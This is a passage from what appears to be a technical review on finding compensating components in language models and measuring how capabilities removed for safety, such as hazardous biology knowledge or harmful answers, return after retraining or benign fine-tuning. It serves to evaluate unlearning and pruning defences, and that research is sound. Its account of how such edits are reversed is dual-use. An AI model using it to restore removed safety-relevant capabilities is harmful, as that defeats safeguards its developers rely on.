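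These scores make the ranking look more accurate than it is at the top. Only 8 of the 141 candidate heads are documented backups, and four of them ranked in the top eight, so deleting the top eight heads would miss half of the known backups. Dividing the second effect by the first, instead of subtracting, placed all eight backups in the top 20, but its overall advantage over subtraction was not statistically reliable.

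The ranking might also have reflected a general reaction to damage. To check, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change in the output. With these as the primary set, the average score was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads. The method also works better when the primary set is missing correct heads than when it includes unrelated ones. Using just one correct name-mover gave a score of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74.

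This test is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by what they did after the name-movers were removed. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second answer key from the intact network alone. It lists five heads that attend to the right name and could copy it but normally contribute little. Three of the five are also documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this key and single ablation scored 0.444, so the circularity probably doesn't explain the main result.

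### Freezing the response

A high rank doesn't prove that a head contributes to the compensation. Gong and colleagues also tested this by ablating the name-movers while freezing eight other heads at their outputs from the intact network, so that those heads couldn't respond to the ablation. Freezing the eight documented backups caused an extra drop of 0.57 logits, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused an extra drop of 0.90. Random sets of eight caused an average extra drop of 0.27, with wide variation.

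The selected heads therefore seem to contribute to compensation, but this test doesn't favour the method over the alternatives. The top eight heads from AtP\* included no documented backups, yet freezing them caused a loss of 1.36 logits. This may be because AtP\* selects generally important heads, possibly including the two that suppress the correct name. Freezing such a head keeps it suppressing the name at full strength, when its effect would otherwise have weakened.

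A separate test compared each head's growth with the compensation it supplied, as measured by freezing. The test covered four groups of removed heads in GPT-2 small, with three sets of prompts for each group. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. Conditional co-ablation is much better at finding the known backups than at predicting how much each head will contribute.

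### Results on other models

No one has documented backups in other models to the same standard, so the test there was less direct. In eight models from six families, the researchers ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. They then compared the damage with that from ablating the same four heads and ten random ones. The ablations that included the chosen heads did more damage in every model, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22.5 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

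This result shows that conditional co-ablation chooses heads that matter in larger models, but not that those models contain hidden backups that only this method can find. A method can score well on the test by choosing any important heads, whether or not they were dormant. AtP\*, which uses only the intact network, did about as well on average, with a ratio of 6.9 against 6.7 for conditional co-ablation.

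### Compensation as released opposition

The rival account is based on a weakness of ablation experiments. Ablating what a counterweight opposes raises the counterweight's contribution, so a researcher who compares only the values before and after may conclude that it has switched on. Two measurements are not enough to distinguish a switch from a proportional response.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually in the four models they tested on true-or-false questions. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact, and the score was the margin between the words for "true" and "false" at the answer position. In each model, a core of one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Replacing the core's activations with those from the other statement in the pair reduced the margin by 53% to 57%.

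They then placed every possible setting of a core neuron on one scale, the dose. If *a* is the neuron's activation on the current statement and *a*′ its activation on the partner, let *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 be the midpoint and Δ = *a*′ − *a* the contrast. Setting the activation to *v* gives the dose

λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

With activations of 4 on the current statement and 2 on its partner, *m* is 3 and Δ is −2:

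| Activation set to | Dose | Effect on the core's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | Intact |
| 3 | 0 | No information about which statement it is |
| 2 | −1 | Signal of the partner statement |
| 0 | −3 | Far beyond the partner's signal |

In this example, zero ablation (the last row) pushes toward the wrong answer three times as strongly as a full swap would, rather than removing the core's signal. On the partner statement, where the two activations change places, zero ablation gives a dose of +3 and strengthens the original signal. Mean ablation is neutral only if the average equals the midpoint. An average of 3.5 would give a dose of +0.5 and leave half of the signal in place.

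The dose also depends on the contrast between the two activations. When they are close together, a small error in the average produces a large dose, and in the real data mean ablation reached doses of up to 5.1. This could explain some of the scatter between prompts that Rushing and Nanda found, since the same ablation would have produced a different dose on each prompt.

### The dose law

For each component downstream of the core, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution at several doses. They replaced its activation with the value from the partner statement, under the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

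*E*(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is the strength of its coupling to the core. A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay because it passes on the core's signal.

Suppose a component has an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5. In the intact network, at a dose of +1, it contributes −1.0 and so opposes the right answer. At a dose of 0, it contributes +0.5. A researcher running an ablation study would measure a rise of 1.5 logits and might report a backup, although neither coefficient changed.

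The researchers tested 81 downstream directions, mostly single neurons, chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted later measurements at +½ and −½ with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

These held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. The response levels off beyond −1, so the zero ablation in the worked example, at −3, would fall outside the range in which the law holds.

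The same team applied the method to the name task by dosing two of the three name-movers. Of the ten later heads in the known circuit, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The strongest slope, −0.89, belonged to one of the two heads that lower the right name's score, and the next strongest was only −0.13. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the seven. Two others didn't respond measurably, and the remaining two couldn't respond because they sit in the same layer as the dosed heads.

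### Predicting the coupling from weights

Each component reads from the residual stream and writes to it through fixed weights. If the core writes in a direction similar to the one another component reads, the core should influence that component strongly. Ahmad and colleagues calculated this alignment for each downstream direction and compared it with the alignment of 2,000 random components in the same layer. The alignment correlated with the measured coupling strength in all four models, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma.

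An analyst who knows the core could therefore estimate from the model file which components would respond most to its loss. The estimate ranks the components but doesn't predict how much each would respond. It also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. Alignment correlated about as well with what each component contributed in the intact network (0.68 to 0.86), so it may succeed partly by identifying the components that matter to the task.

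In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.82 for the weights that form a head's query, which help determine where the head attends, and was not significant for the weights that form keys or values. This makes sense if the later heads use what the name-movers have written to decide where to attend, but the evidence comes from just ten heads.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The proof about dormant backups applies only to scores that describe one unit at a time, so it is consistent with the success of weight alignment, which describes a relation between two units. Gong and colleagues tested another relational score, ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output varied with that of the name-movers across prompts in the intact network. This ranking required no ablation and scored 0.93 at finding the backups, nearly as high as conditional co-ablation.

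It was less successful at reproducing the backups' effect. Removing its top eight heads along with the name-movers gave margins that differed by an average of 1.79 logits from those produced by removing the documented backups. The average difference was 0.99 for heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads. Even a difference of 0.99 is large compared with the intact model's margin of 2.57.

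A straight line in the dose experiment doesn't rule out dormant backups either. In the toy network, B contributes 2 × (1 − P), so its contribution rises steadily from 0 to 2 as P declines from 1 to 0. If P = 1 corresponds to a dose of +1 and P = 0 to a dose of 0, B's contribution is *E*(λ) = 2 − 2λ, with an own value of 2 and a γ of −2. The perfectly dormant backup from the proof therefore fits the dose law and counts as a counterweight, although it opposes nothing in the intact network. Weight alignment would miss it, because B never reads what P writes and their contributions combine only at the output.

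The documented backups in GPT-2 small resemble B more than opponents. The losses from ablating them one at a time in the intact network add up to 0.37 logits, so on balance they were already contributing to the right name. "Released opposition" accurately describes the two heads that push against the right name, but it is misleading for most of the backups.

The accounts differ on whether compensating components respond gradually or stay silent until the damage passes some threshold. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name-movers in four equal steps, the backups' output grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. This nearly linear growth supports the gradual view, though an average over eight heads could hide thresholds in individual heads. Ahmad and colleagues concede that some components elsewhere may really be silent until an ablation.

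The results for head 6 of layer 10 are difficult to reconcile. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution to the margin tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name-movers were removed. In the dose experiment, its contribution stayed flat at every dose. That experiment left the third name-mover undosed, but this cannot explain the difference, because the third name-mover is in the same layer as head 6 and so has no influence on it.

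The difference may come from the interventions. Dosing changes the name that the name-movers write, while zero ablation stops them from writing any name. A head that responds to a missing name would react only to the ablation. The two papers also measured the head's contribution differently, and neither tested which explanation is right.

Measurements in a larger model suggest that both mechanisms operate at once. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from heads that suppress the predicted name, 0.51 from all other heads and MLP layers, and the remainder from normalisation. The suppressing heads subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so reducing their suppression further could restore little more. With 20 or more heads ablated, the other heads and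 MLP layers restored at least twice as much as the suppressing heads.

Another experiment on the Pythia models hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads but left it visible to the rest of the network. The backups hardly changed, although they had increased their contribution after a full ablation. They seem to respond to wider changes in the computation, not directly to the retrieval heads. If so, an alignment score that considers only direct connections will miss them. The score should work better for the suppressing heads, which reacted when their direct input changed.

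### Using the rankings to plan a deletion

Conditional co-ablation and the dose law tend to identify different components. The invented counterweight above contributes −1.0 logits to the right answer in the intact network and +0.5 once the core's signal is gone. Conditional co-ablation squares these effects, so the counterweight's score would fall from 1 to 0.25 and it would rank near the bottom, even though its change adds 1.5 logits to the right answer. The method selects components whose importance grows, so it can miss those that only stop opposing the right answer. Weight alignment can flag both kinds but doesn't distinguish between them, and someone editing the network would need to know which is which before deleting either.

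Both methods also assume that the analyst already knows which components normally produce the behaviour. Finding them took detailed work even for the name task. The true-or-false task had a core of one or two neurons, but it involves a single judgement at a single answer position. A dangerous capability that a model uses over pages of free text may have no such small core. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their law extends to generated text.

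An editor who has a primary set could add the backups to it, run conditional co-ablation again, and repeat until no candidate shows much growth. The name task would need at least one more round, because half of the margin remains without the name-movers and all eight backups. Neither method predicts how much of a capability will remain after a deletion, so the editor would still have to delete the components and measure what remains.

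## Measuring recovery when the network is trained again

Engineers who prune language models to make them cheaper to run usually retrain them to recover the lost performance, as Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*. When an edit is meant to remove a capability for safety, the same recovery means the edit has failed.

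### The measurement

How much a model recovers depends on the retraining, so researchers need to fix the training data, the amount of training and the threshold for recovery before they see any scores. They also need to decide whether to hold the deleted weights at zero during retraining, because otherwise training can rebuild the component in its old place.

During retraining, they test the removed capability at regular intervals and plot the scores as a recovery curve, from which they can read off the recovery time. The score at any point also gives a

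recovered fraction = (score now − score after the edit) / (original score − score after the edit)

which is 0 if nothing has come back and 1 if the model has returned to its original score.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* recorded such a curve for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The edit used gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse so that the model gets worse at the forget data. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 64.8% to 38.9%. After 25 steps of retraining it had returned to 61.0%, a recovered fraction of 85%, and after 100 steps the fraction was 99%. The recovery time is at most 25 steps if the accuracy threshold is 60% but longer if it is 64%, so a single figure can make the same edit look fragile or fairly durable.

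### Comparison networks

Neither recovery time nor the recovered fraction means much alone. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that the number of steps a model takes to relearn something is not enough to determine whether it had hidden the knowledge or lost it. Comparing the model with a network that never had the capability, as recommended earlier, addresses this.

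*Lost but not erased* (2026) compared relearning with first-time learning in speech models. Its "adoptee" model learned one language, switched completely to another, and then learned the first one again. When the lost language was German, the adoptee reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only the second language. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had switched from a third language, so the advantage didn't come merely from having learned two languages. The model had retained something from its early German training, but the reduction was modest, and someone who saw only the adoptee's learning curve could easily have credited all of the relearning to memory.

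The result also depends on how the comparison network was kept from learning the capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) retrained models with 1.8 billion parameters on medical text. A model edited with RMU (the activation-scrambling method) needed a thirteenth as many tokens to recover as a model trained with the medical tokens removed, but two thirds as many as a model trained with whole medical documents removed. Perhaps document filtering left medical passages in documents on other subjects. Either filtered model could be used as the one that "never had" the knowledge, and the choice changes the result almost ninefold.

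A different control, a random deletion of equal size, shows whether the edit affected something specific to the capability or whether any deletion that large would have had the same effect. The intact network should receive the same retraining, because extra training can raise its score too.

### Deleting half of the neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early experiment that lacked most of these controls. They trained small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Then they ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to place names than to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the labelling task. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds. A perfect score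 is 1.

| Model and deletion | Original | After deletion | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

For DistilBERT, the recovered fraction after two epochs is (0.915 − 0.034) / (0.937 − 0.034), or about 98%. Two epochs might have been enough for the model to learn the labelling task afresh, because the retraining data contained more than 7,000 labelled place names and the model had originally learned the task in only three epochs. Testing this would require removing the same neurons from a DistilBERT that had never learned the task and training it in the same way.

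The deletion was also too unselective to be useful as a safety edit. The scores in the table cover all kinds of names, and DistilBERT's overall score fell about as steeply as its score on place names alone.

For DistilGPT2, the recovered fraction after deleting the place-name neurons is 141%. The retrained model did better than the original, presumably because the original had not finished learning, so researchers need to give the intact network the same extra training to interpret the figure.

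A more serious problem is that deleting random neurons cut DistilGPT2's F1 by about half, whereas deleting the neurons ranked highest for place names cut it by only 11%. If the ranking had found the neurons that the task depended on, deleting them should have lowered F1 more than deleting random ones. In this model, at least, the top-ranked neurons seem to respond to place names without contributing much to labelling them.

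Lo and colleagues interpret the slower return to the original score after random deletion as a sign that rapid recovery is specific to the loss of concept neurons. But the randomly damaged model gained 0.111 in the first two epochs, while the model that lost concept neurons gained 0.069. The randomly damaged model took longer to regain its original score because its score had fallen further.

A recent safety edit did much better on this control. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weights that most supported harmful answers, except those important for ordinary tasks. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights was enough to reduce harmful answers sharply, even under known methods for getting round a model's refusals. Zeroing random weights of matching size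 didn't have this effect, so the behaviour depended on the selected weights.

Further training on harmful examples still largely restored the behaviour. Before this training, the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning had disrupted the production of harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them.

### Where the relearned concept goes

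In DistilBERT, the last layer originally had the largest share of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After deletion and retraining, its share fell to 9%, and the fourth of the six layers had the largest, at 20%. The concept had moved to earlier layers. In GPT-2, it ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

Lo and colleagues report a similar move for DistilGPT2, but their evidence is inconsistent. The last layer holds 26% of the intact model's responsive neurons in one of their tables and 7% in another.

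"Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts" suggests that the neurons that took over were "primed" because they already responded to related words. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most strongly to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". By the eighth epoch they included both "Bronze" and "Maltese", so the neuron had added the new concept to its old one.

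This is plausible, since a neuron that responds to nationalities needs only a small adjustment to respond to places. However, Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship is loose. In DistilGPT2, most neurons responded to similar words before and after retraining, whether or not they had begun responding to place names, so the similarity doesn't identify the neurons that took over.

Retraining can restore an ability in its original components instead of moving it to new ones. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained a model on corrupted data until its usual mechanism for a number-comparison task broke down, then retrained it on clean data for three epochs. The original attention heads returned to their old roles. The corrupted training had left those heads available for reuse, which suggests that relearning tends to reuse the original components when it can and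 relies on others when the originals have been deleted.

### Retraining around permanent damage

Freezing the damaged parts during retraining is one way to stop the network from recovering the capability through them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging Brains and Models* with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token.

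Researchers damaged each expert in turn to see which mattered for grammar and which for meaning. They then damaged about 100 of the experts most important for one ability or the other by replacing their weights with random values. They froze those experts and retrained the undamaged ones, either on everyday dialogues or on examples from the test itself.

| Ability | Intact | Damaged | After dialogues | After test-like data |
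|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (accuracy) | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 98.9% |
| Meaning (correlation with human ratings) | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 0.619 |

In the grammar test, the network chooses which of two sentences is correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. After the dialogues, the recovered fraction was 44% for grammar and 25% for meaning. The recovery of "over 40%" given in the paper's summary applies only to grammar.

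Grammar made 70% of its gain over the first quarter of the dialogues, while meaning made about three quarters of its gain over the last quarter. Stopping early and extrapolating would therefore have underestimated the recovery of meaning.

Training on test-like data raised both scores above those of the intact model, and the grammar score far above, so recovery alone can't explain the gains. The researchers held back 30% of the items for testing, but these came from the same benchmark as the training items, so the model probably learned how to do this kind of test. Training the intact model on the same items would have shown how much of the gain came from this. Ablating 100 randomly chosen experts and retraining the model would also have shown whether it recovers as easily from losing any 100 experts.

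Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, compared temporary with permanent damage. Their network recognised both faces and objects in photographs. In its last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for patterns), they found the 20% of units whose loss most impaired each task. Ablating the face units cut face accuracy from 92.5% to 30.5%. (The paper gives the drop as 59.8 points, but its own accuracies imply 62.1.)

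They then retrained the network, ablating the units either only at the start or throughout. Face recognition returned to its original level or higher in both cases. It recovered even when they kept both the face and object units off and trained the two tasks together. Object recognition declined only when they retrained on faces alone, which looks like ordinary forgetting of an unpractised task.

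After retraining, the researchers ablated the original units again to see whether the network had gone back to using them. It relied on the object units about as much as before. It relied on the face units more after retraining on both tasks than after retraining on faces alone. Competition between tasks therefore seems to push a network back towards its old way of dividing units between them, perhaps because there is less spare capacity.

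With the face units permanently off, ablating the object units harmed object recognition about as much as it originally had. Miao and Dobs infer from this that face recognition had not moved into the object units. Measuring how that ablation affected face recognition would have been a more direct test.

As with DistilBERT, every network that recovered face recognition had been retrained on a large set of labelled faces. The experiment shows that the deleted units were not necessary for the task, but it can't show whether the remaining layers had kept any information about particular faces. They may well have kept a lot, since only one layer was damaged.

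### Withholding the answers

Retraining a network on data that contain the ablated capability is a suitable way to estimate how much training someone with such data would need to restore it. It is poor evidence of what the edit left behind, because the network could be learning everything from scratch. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others.

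The facts have to be independent, such as the years in which unrelated events took place, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The researchers applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Retraining could not bring back the dates in the test set if unlearning had removed them. But if the model had only learned to withhold dates, reversing that habit for some facts should reverse it for the others.

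They gave the intact model the same retraining and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the edited model after retraining / accuracy of the intact model after retraining

With Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Most of the information was therefore still in the weights after unlearning.

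The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. Suppose the intact model scores 64% on questions with four options. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 39%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 56%, which is still 80% of the way from guessing to the intact model's score.

Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning can look more robust when the model learned the facts in an extra round of fine-tuning instead of in its original training. This is a reason for caution about the comparison of RMU with pruning described earlier, because the model had to forget invented authors, which it could have learned about only through fine-tuning.

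In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to direct edits of weights. Their method, PISCES, uses an auxiliary network to split the weights of the MLP layers into interpretable features, and then suppresses those that belong to a concept such as Harry Potter or uranium. For retraining, they used text about the concept from which they had filtered out the answers to the test questions. Scores are percentages of the original accuracy:

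| Model and method | After the edit | After retraining | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 65.4 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 93.2 | 93% |

Editing the features directly was more durable than RMU, but both models regained much of what they had lost. Some of this recovery could be new learning, because an article about uranium may contain hints about a withheld answer.

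MEMIT, a method for editing individual facts, looked as durable as PISCES in Gemma, with 52.1% after retraining. But it had reduced the model's score on a broad general-knowledge exam to 57% of the original, compared with 97% for PISCES, and a badly damaged model may learn less from any training. Shilov and colleagues controlled for this by also comparing models that started retraining with similar performance on retain data.

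### Recovery from unrelated data

If a capability returns after training on unrelated data, that data can't have supplied it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. Their two-layer networks decide whether a list of true-or-false inputs satisfies any of several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each clause is visible in the first layer's weights, so a clause can stand in for a concept.

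They erased one clause in three ways while preserving the others. Gradient ascent was one. Another was to train the network further on the clause, note how the weights changed, and subtract that change from the original weights (a "task vector"). The third was to start a new network from random weights and train it to imitate the original on the other clauses only. They then retrained for up to 60 steps and recorded when the network again recognised 80% of the cases that satisfied the erased clause. The table gives the median for the networks that got there:

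| Erasure | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 steps | 9 steps | 37 steps (54% never) |
| Task vector | 10 steps | 10 steps | 14 steps (17% never) |
| New network | 17 steps | Never | Never |

The new network is close to one that never had the capability, and it behaved very differently from the others. It didn't recover within the limit even when it was retrained on all the clauses, including the erased one. Kodama and colleagues suggest that it had encoded the other clauses in a way that left little capacity for another.

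The other two methods had barely altered the pattern of weights. To see how training on the other clauses undid these erasures, the researchers compared the change that would take the erased weights back to the original ones, *d*₀, with the change that retraining made, *d*. They calculated the share of *d*'s length that lay along the same line as *d*₀. For the erased clause, this share averaged between 0.98 and 1.00. A random change would average only about 0.3 to 0.4 in vectors this short, so retraining had largely retraced the erasing update rather than changing the weights at random until the clause reappeared.

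The figure is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks. All the inputs in a clause play the same role, so almost any training tends to move their weights together, which alone would put *d* and *d*₀ on nearly the same line. The measure also doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement along that line. The better evidence of a reversal is that the networks recognised the clause again. All three erasures worked by training, so the result may not apply to erasure by setting weights to zero.

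Large language models can also recover in this way. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reported that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the performance that two unlearning methods had removed. According to *BLUR* (2025), training on harmless general text restored some biosecurity knowledge, and recovery was greater when the new data overlapped more with the forget data.

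"Unrelated" text is hard to define, however. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the effect to sentence structure, so text on a different subject could still revive an answer if its sentences have the same form. Researchers therefore need to report how similar the retraining text is to the forgotten material in form as well as topic. They also need the same comparison networks as before. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies networks that store facts as links between entities, applies the same fine-tuning to a network retrained without the forgotten facts and counts only recovery beyond what that network shows.

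A network's failure to recover when trained on unrelated data is only weak evidence that the edit removed anything. More than half of the networks that had a clause erased by gradient ascent never recovered it when trained on the other clauses. But when Kodama and colleagues trained these networks on the erased clause itself, the networks needed a median of 7 steps, compared with 17 for the new network, so they had probably kept most of what the clause requires.

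### Slow relearning without removal

A long recovery time can also be misleading. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules, then continued training it on text that used only half of the rules. The model soon stopped using the other half in its output, but it could still interpret them in its input for far longer.

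One experiment measured relearning by training the model on the full language again and counting the steps until it used the dropped rules nearly as often as it should. For comparison, the same network was trained from random weights. When relearning began soon after the model had stopped using the rules, it regained the upper three levels faster than the untrained network learned them. It was slower on the lowest level because it first had to unlearn avoiding those rules. Relearning a capability more slowly than an untrained network learns it therefore does not prove that the capability was removed.

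The longer the restricted training had lasted, the longer relearning took at every level. This slowdown began while the model still represented the rules internally but was making them less and less probable. At that stage, recovery time alone would have suggested that the edit was gradually removing the rules, although a simple classifier could still read them almost perfectly from the model's activations. Much later, the model lost these representations too, along with most of its advantage over the untrained network. These relearning results come from a single training run.

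## Forecasting relearning from the edited weights

Retraining tests are slow, and each one covers only the training somebody thought to try. A developer would prefer a number they could compute right after the edit, without retraining, to estimate how long the capability will stay ablated.

A model's score on the removed capability right after the edit is a poor predictor of relearning. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues described earlier, which used a 3-billion-parameter model, RMU looked slightly better than pruning after the edit but much worse after retraining. The order also reversed in a 7-billion-parameter model. RMU cut accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 45% to 27%, close to chance, while pruning cut it only to 34%. After further training on retain data alone, the RMU model scored 42% and the pruned model 38%.

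The same paper compares several ways of removing facts about invented authors from a 1-billion-parameter model. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget data with ordinary training on the retain data. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the model to give lower probability to the answers in the forget data. Neuron pruning deletes whole neurons that respond more to forget data than to retain data, while Chen and colleagues' own method deletes individual weights. Retraining used a mixture of forget and retain data.

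| Model | Score after edit | Rise after retraining | Weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.056 | 0.644 | 1.3 |
| GradDiff | 0.082 | 0.430 | 0.8 |
| NPO | 0.096 | 0.300 | 1.1 |
| Neuron pruning | 0.131 | 0.144 | 120 |
| Weight pruning | 0.062 | 0.059 | 111 |
| Never saw the facts | 0.060 | 0.010 | 3.3 |

In the first four rows, the models that scored lowest after the edit relearned the most. The RMU and weight-pruning models scored almost the same after the edit, but the RMU model then relearned about ten times as much.

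### Distance from the original weights

The last column of the table shows how far each model's weights lie from those of the original:

weight distance = √ Σ (edited weight − original weight)²

If an edit barely changes the weights, a little training might reverse it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. In one experiment, they tried to make a network forget 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that photograph.

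Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on these photographs to around 50%, about the level of a network trained without them. Further training on the retain data alone raised the unlearned networks' accuracy to nearly 100%, while the network trained without the photographs stayed at about 50%. The methods that failed in this way had moved the weights only a short distance. Methods that shrink the weights while training on retain data had moved them further, and their networks relearned less.

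Siddiqui and colleagues then designed edits to increase the distance from the original weights. One rewarded the network directly for this distance, and another added random noise to every weight before training on the retain data. These two edits resisted relearning best, which is better evidence than the correlation alone, but they also led to the lowest accuracy on new photographs.

Distance can mislead because random damage also moves weights far. Chen and colleagues added noise to a 14-billion-parameter model until its weights had moved 404 units, nearly as far as the 443 units from weight pruning. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 58% to 56%, so the noise had removed almost nothing that retraining could recover. Training on retain data then lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for the pruned model. This is why the noise looks at least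 as durable as the pruning when judged by distance and by the change under retraining.

A model can also relearn little despite being close to the original. In the table, the model that never saw the facts relearned the least, though it lies only 3.3 units from the original. Neuron pruning moved the weights slightly further than weight pruning but allowed more than twice as much relearning. Distance may still help predict relearning when the edits are of similar kinds and have all been shown to remove the capability, as in many of the image experiments.

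### The path between the original and edited weights

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a second predictor, linear mode connectivity. It uses a series of networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the original and the edited network:

weights(*t*) = (1 − *t*) × original weights + *t* × edited weights

Here *t* runs from 0 to 1. The two networks are linearly connected if performance holds up along the whole line. If performance collapses partway, there is a barrier between them.

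A barrier separated the original image classifier from the one retrained from scratch. Some of the more resistant edits also produced barriers, but SCRUB, an unlearning method whose effects were easy to reverse, did not. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed an edit to create a barrier. It produced a larger barrier than the other methods but resisted relearning less than the two edits that increased distance, so the researchers judged distance the more reliable predictor.

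The barrier was almost useless for predicting relearning in language models. Chen and colleagues found no barrier in any of 42 edited versions of the 1-billion-parameter model, which included both the fragile RMU edits and the durable weight-pruning edits. Only neuron pruning produced one. The absence of a barrier therefore doesn't show that an edit is fragile.

The path can still show how an edit works. Cheng and Amiri followed it for models trained to forget books and news articles in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026). The models behaved much like the original along much of the path, and strong forgetting appeared only near particular points. They lost the ability to reproduce the text word for word before they lost the ability to answer questions about it. If retraining retraces the edit, as it seemed to in Kodama and colleagues' small networks,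 it may recover the knowledge by undoing only the last part of the path.

Cheng and Amiri also looked for paths between unlearned models and models retrained without the forget data. Of the methods they tested, only NPO gave a smooth path on measures of forgetting. Models unlearned with the other methods probably reach scores similar to those of the retrained models through a different mechanism.

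Two edited models can be linearly connected in weight space and still relearn at different speeds. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) unlearned hazardous knowledge using either the whole forget set or a random 5% of it. Unlearning performance stayed almost constant along the straight line between the resulting models' weights. But after further training on school mathematics problems, models unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO) recovered biology knowledge faster if their forget sets had been small.

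### The alignment gap

Chen and colleagues propose a predictor, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, that accounts for which weights moved. It is high when an edit changes weights that matter mainly for the forget data and leaves alone those that matter mainly for the retain data.

Each weight *w* multiplies one input. Let *f* be the typical strength of that input on forget data and *r* its strength on retain data, both measured in the original model. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

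forget importance = |*w*| × *f* / *r*

retain importance = |*w*| × *r* / *f*

The score compares these two lists of importances with the list of squared weight changes:

gap = cos(forget importance, squared change) − cos(retain importance, squared change)

The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. It ignores the overall size of the edit, so the gap measures only where the edit fell.

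In an invented network with two weights, both equal to 1, suppose the first weight's input has strength 4 on forget data and 1 on retain data, and the second has the reverse. The forget importances are 4 and 0.25, and the retain importances are 0.25 and 4. Three edits of the same size then receive very different scores:

| Edit | Weight distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the first weight | 1 | 0.94 |
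| Change both equally | 1 | 0 |
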